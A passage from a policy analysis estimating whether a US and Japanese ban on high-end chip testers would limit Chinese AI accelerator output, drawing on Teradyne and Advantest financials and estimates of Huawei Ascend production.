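| Revenue from China, million dollars | 315 | 375 | 451 |
| Total revenue, million dollars | 2,676 | 2,820 | 3,190 |
| China's share | 11.8% | 13.3% | 14.1% |

China's share of Teradyne's revenue then fell to 11% in the first quarter of 2026, from 19% a year earlier. But Teradyne's total revenue nearly doubled over that year, from $686 million to $1,282 million, so its revenue from China rose from about $130 million to $141 million. Demand for AI chips raised Taiwan's share from 28% to 41%, which lowered China's share.

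Teradyne's country figures include robots and other products as well as chip testers. Semiconductor test brought in 79% of the company's revenue in 2025. If the proportion was the same in China, its revenue there from semiconductor test was about $357 million. Teradyne assigns revenue to the country where the customer's site is, so sales to a foreign-owned plant in Shanghai count as revenue from China.

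Teradyne doesn't publish AI-related sales by country. Its worldwide revenue from testers for computing chips rose from $109 million in 2023 to $753 million in 2025, an increase of $644 million. Its revenue from China for all products rose by $136 million. Even if testers for computing chips had accounted for that whole increase, China would have contributed about a fifth of the growth in Teradyne's revenue from these testers.

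Teradyne tells investors that it can't quantify the effect of the controls on its sales. But it says that compliance has limited its ability to compete in certain regions, that adding some Chinese companies to the Entity List has hurt its business with them, and that the rule on military end users has affected sales to certain customers. These statements are good evidence that the controls stop some sales, but not that the customers made fewer chips as a result, since some could have bought from Advantest or used machines they already had.

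The growth in Teradyne's China revenue doesn't rule out an effect from the controls. If sales to listed companies had fallen by $50 million between 2023 and 2025 while sales to everyone else in China rose by $186 million, Teradyne would have reported the same $136 million increase.

Advantest (2026) also reported higher Chinese sales of both SoC and memory testers in the year to March 2026, though its SoC tester sales there fell in the last quarter. China made up about 22% of Advantest's sales in the year to March 2025, according to an earnings call transcript on the investor site Stock Alarm, and about 19% in April–June 2026. As with Teradyne, the share fell while total sales were rising quickly. Total sales for April–September 2026 were 60.5% higher than a year earlier, according to Advantest's *Consolidated Financial Results of FY2026 Q2*.

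### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei doesn't publish its Ascend output, so outsiders estimate it from the supply of parts or from people who know its plans. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis put output at 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. They estimated how many processor dies Huawei could get from SMIC and from a stock of more than 2.9 million made by TSMC, then compared this with the supply of HBM. China had acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each.

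Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not processor dies. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. They thought Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend chips that year unless it got more foreign HBM.

The research group Epoch AI has a similar estimate for 2025, about 800,000 units, but expects 1.5 million in 2026. It adds up what each source of memory could support:

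- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower and more easily available kind of memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, using the rest of the foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

Half of the expected output therefore comes from a chip that Huawei seems to have designed to cope with the HBM shortage. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which makes it less useful for tasks that require constantly reading large amounts of data. The shortage has lowered the quality of Huawei's chips as well as limiting their number.

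The two estimates for 2025 are not fully independent, because Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis figures for China's HBM supply. A third estimate is much lower. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025) relays an account from Bloomberg's sources, who said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated. The same sources expected the whole Ascend line to use up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 accelerators at two dies each.

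Huawei may have changed its plans after that report. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But a company's forecast can be too optimistic, and an estimate based on memory supply assumes that every other part of production keeps up.

Other Chinese designers add to the total. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips that year, and the main obstacles are supplies of HBM and SMIC wafers. That target plus Epoch's figure for Huawei would put Chinese output at about two million chips.

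| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Main limit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 Ascends | Under 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM | HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 Ascends | 1.5 million Ascends | HBM |
| Bloomberg's sources, via IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | US sanctions |
| Cambricon's target, via Tom's Hardware | Not given | 500,000 Cambricon chips | Wafers and HBM |

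### Is testing one of the limits?

None of these sources describes testing as the main limit, which is some evidence against a serious tester shortage. But the two detailed models could not have shown a shortage, because they calculate output from wafers, yields and memory, with no input for tester capacity. If a lack of testers had held back 100,000 accelerators in 2025, both models' production estimates would still have included them.

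Output also grew after BIS tightened its rules on foreign-made testers in December 2024. If Patel and colleagues are right, Huawei shipped 59% more Ascend chips in 2025 than in 2024. TSMC had made many of the dies and Samsung much of the HBM, but the finished packages still needed testing, and whoever tested them had enough capacity for the increase. Output might have grown more without the December rules, though the HBM shortage makes that less likely.

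The number of testers needed is also small. The earlier example came to 83 testers per million accelerators, assuming that every package worked. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% in part of its model, which would raise the figure to 104. At about 100 testers per million, Huawei and Cambricon would need 200 for two million accelerators, or 100 to 600 using the wider range of 50 to 300 per million. Advantest alone seems to sell about 200 SoC testers in China every three months.

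Huawei can't simply buy those machines, but it doesn't need to if test houses can do the work. Its newest design, the Ascend 950, may also need less tester time. According to Epoch AI, each of its two processor dies is about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 in the 910C. Smaller dies are more likely to work, so a plant has to probe fewer of them for each accelerator.

A shortage of memory testers at CXMT could still be contributing to the HBM shortage, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Huawei would experience a lack of testers as a shortage of HBM, and an outside analyst might blame low yields or too few wafers. In the earlier illustration, the HBM for a million accelerators needed 23 to 59 memory testers. At that rate, CXMT's 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 accelerators, would need 6 to 15. Even five times that number would be modest for a company that already tests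 ordinary memory on a large scale.

### Compute that doesn't depend on Chinese testers

Chinese companies can also get computing power from chips tested abroad. A shortage of test equipment in China wouldn't affect that supply, and might increase demand for it.

US licences could be the largest such source. BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

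The records, dated 11 May, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped." Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping its H200 to China despite receiving some licences. The approvals therefore show what BIS was willing to allow but don't establish what Chinese companies received.

If all the approved chips had arrived, and all were Nvidia H200s or AMD MI325Xs, they would have provided at least as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for 2026. Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, based on calculation speed. By that measure, the 1.5 million Ascends Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, and an MI325X is faster.

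Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled HBM from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, and calls the result highly speculative. Smuggled HBM has normally passed its memory tests before it reaches China, but an Ascend chip made with it still needs an SoC tester. A smuggled Nvidia GPU needs no further factory testing.

Chinese companies also rent chips in overseas data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this in its November 2026 rule, which aims to prevent companies from China and other countries of concern from training advanced AI models on American chips abroad. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. The rule could reduce the computing power available to Chinese AI developers without affecting Chinese chip output, or could even increase that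 output by sending more customers to Huawei.

### Evidence from the wider equipment controls

Controls on other chipmaking equipment have had clearer effects. According to Epoch AI, SMIC will probably stay at 5- to 7-nanometre-class production until at least 2030 without the most advanced lithography machines, while Nvidia's chips will have about twice as many transistors in the same area. Patel and colleagues also argue that the controls work. They estimated that if Huawei had enough HBM for all the dies China could make, it could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000.

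That comparison probably overstates the controls' effect. CXMT was new to HBM and would have needed time to learn how to make it even with every machine it wanted. Huawei also made up for part of the shortage by using other memory, which is the main reason Epoch's 2026 estimate is so much higher. And the comparison mostly concerns the ban on selling HBM itself, not the controls on equipment.

Patel and colleagues also describe how buyers stockpile before new rules take effect. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In that month, Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China, more than half of the total stockpile. Equipment makers in allied countries can have even more time to sell, because Japan and the Netherlands often match a US control six months later or not at all.

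Such controls can weaken over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined US equipment makers in 2022, before the October controls. The three largest had told investors they could supply listed Chinese chipmakers from factories abroad if necessary. CSET warned that a US-only control might push production overseas, and that extending US law to foreign-made goods would give companies a reason to stop using American technology. It recommended controls agreed with allies instead.

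CSET was making a prediction, and found no company that said it had moved production because of trade tensions. It listed local talent and foreign acquisitions as Teradyne's reasons for working abroad. Contractors now build many of Teradyne's testers in Malaysia and Thailand, and the company has invested heavily in its own production in the Philippines. Those locations fit the prediction, but Teradyne could also have chosen them for lower costs or better access to Asian customers.

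Evidence that controls speed up Chinese substitution is harder to interpret. SiCarrier, the equipment maker linked to Huawei, recently raised $2.8 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. But Chinese companies also develop equipment they can still import. Hybrid bonding machines, for example, were mostly free of export controls when Epoch AI examined them. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. A few months later, Naura, a Chinese company, introduced its own. Fear of future controls may have encouraged both the imports and the Chinese development.

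The evidence from lithography applies only partly to testers. Without an advanced lithography machine, SMIC can't make the same transistors at the same cost by running an older one for longer, but a test house can often make up for a slower tester with more hours or more machines. The evidence on stockpiling applies better, since a tester bought before a ban can work for years afterwards.

### The case for banning high-end testers

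A direct ban would go further than the MATCH Act's limits on particular facilities because it would cover every Chinese buyer. Supporters could argue that few types of equipment are as easy to cut off, because two companies in two allied countries could stop most of the supply and Chinese makers provide only about 5% of the SoC testers bought in China.

A ban on sales to every Chinese buyer would also cover unlisted test houses, so BIS would no longer have to prove that a particular tester was for Huawei.

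The effect could grow with each generation of chips. Huawei plans to double the performance of its accelerators twice between the Ascend 950 and the 970, which is due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, which need more current and longer tests. If the ban also covered power cards, spare parts and software, owners would find it harder to adapt their existing testers to the new chips.

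A ban that had no effect during the HBM shortage might start to have one in 2028, when China expects to make much more HBM. Delaying the ban until then would give Chinese companies two more years to buy imported testers and improve domestic ones.

### The case against a ban

China needs so few testers for AI chips that it may already have enough. At Advantest's recent pace, a six-month gap between a US announcement and a matching Japanese rule would let about 400 more SoC testers into China. If it takes 100 testers to test a million accelerators a year, those 400 could test 4 million. Competition from Advantest's customers elsewhere might keep Chinese buyers from ordering many more than usual during the gap, but the usual 400 would be enough for China's AI chips.

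A general-purpose tester is also easy to reassign. An AI accelerator is worth far more than an ordinary chip, so a test house short of machines could use its best testers for accelerators and test simpler chips on Chinese machines. The ban would then hurt makers of phone, network and car chips most. It could also hurt foreign companies that have chips tested in China, unless it exempted their plants.

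The lost sales would matter to both tester makers. Teradyne had $451 million of revenue from China in 2025. At the company's overall gross margin of 58%, the gross profit on that revenue would be about $263 million. That is more than half of what Teradyne spent on engineering and development, although a ban on high-end testers would affect only part of the profit. Advantest could lose more, because its SoC testers would bring in about $1.5 billion a year in China if its business there stayed at the level of April–June 2026.

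The immediate loss might be small while both companies can sell those machines elsewhere, but it would grow if the AI boom slowed. Advantest tells investors that its planned capacity of about 10,000 SoC testers a year includes a buffer and doesn't equal expected sales. If orders fell, it would have idle capacity and no Chinese market for its high-end machines.

A ban would also give Chinese tester makers customers they have struggled to win. At the recent pace, China imports roughly 15 to 16 billion yuan of SoC testers a year, about three times Changchuan's total revenue in 2025. If test houses couldn't buy a V93000 or an UltraFLEXplus, many would have to convert their test programs to run on Chinese testers, and the Chinese makers would get the orders and factory experience they need to improve.

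A US-only ban would be the worst version, because Teradyne would lose its Chinese customers while those customers could still buy from Advantest. The United States could block those sales by extending its own law to Advantest's machines, but that would give Advantest a reason to remove American technology from its testers, as CSET warned in 2022 about equipment makers in general.

### A rough estimate for one year and three years

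Suppose the United States and Japan both ban sales of high-end SoC testers to China, along with spare parts and service, from the start of 2027. Suppose also that without the ban, Chinese chipmakers could ship 2.5 million accelerators in 2027 and 5 million in 2029. These figures are probably too high, since Huawei's foreign HBM stockpile is running out, and overestimating shipments makes the ban look more effective.

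The number of suitable testers already in China is the hardest input to estimate. This estimate uses 800, about a year of Advantest's recent SoC tester sales there. Some of those machines belong to foreign companies or lack the right cards, but Chinese plants also own Teradyne testers and machines bought in earlier years. The estimate also assumes that 10% of the testers stop working each year without official parts and service. The table leaves out Chinese-made testers.

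| | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that could otherwise ship in the year | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Imported testers still working | 720 | 583 |
| Testers needed at 100 per million | 250 | 500 |
| Output lost | None | None |
| Testers needed at 300 per million | 750 | 1,500 |
| Output lost | 4% | 61% |

At 100 testers per million, the ban doesn't affect output in the first or third year if accelerators get priority over other chips. At 300 per million, it barely affects output in the first year but stops most of it in the third.

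Chinese companies would have three years to prevent that. If Chinese makers supplied machines equal to 200 imported testers by the end of 2029, the loss in the second case would fall from 61% to 48%. If chipmakers also cut test time in half, the loss would disappear, but more faulty chips would pass testing.

The size of the existing fleet also matters. If only 400 suitable testers were available when the ban began, 360 would be left after one year, still more than the 250 needed at 100 per million. After three years, 292 would be left for work that needs 500, a 42% shortfall. Chinese makers would then have to supply the equivalent of about 208 imported testers. They could plausibly do that in three years, since their machines would only need to handle the ordinary chips now tested on imported ones.

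The most uncertain assumption for 2029 is that today's testers can test that year's accelerators. If the Ascend 970 needs more current than the installed power cards can supply, having 583 working testers won't be enough.

On these assumptions, a ban would probably reduce Chinese AI chip output by 0–5% in the first year and 0–15% in the third. There is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that the third-year loss would be much larger, mainly because of the power problem or because the tester fleet is much smaller than assumed. These percentages are judgements, not results of the calculation, and a reliable count of the testers now used for Ascend chips could change them considerably.
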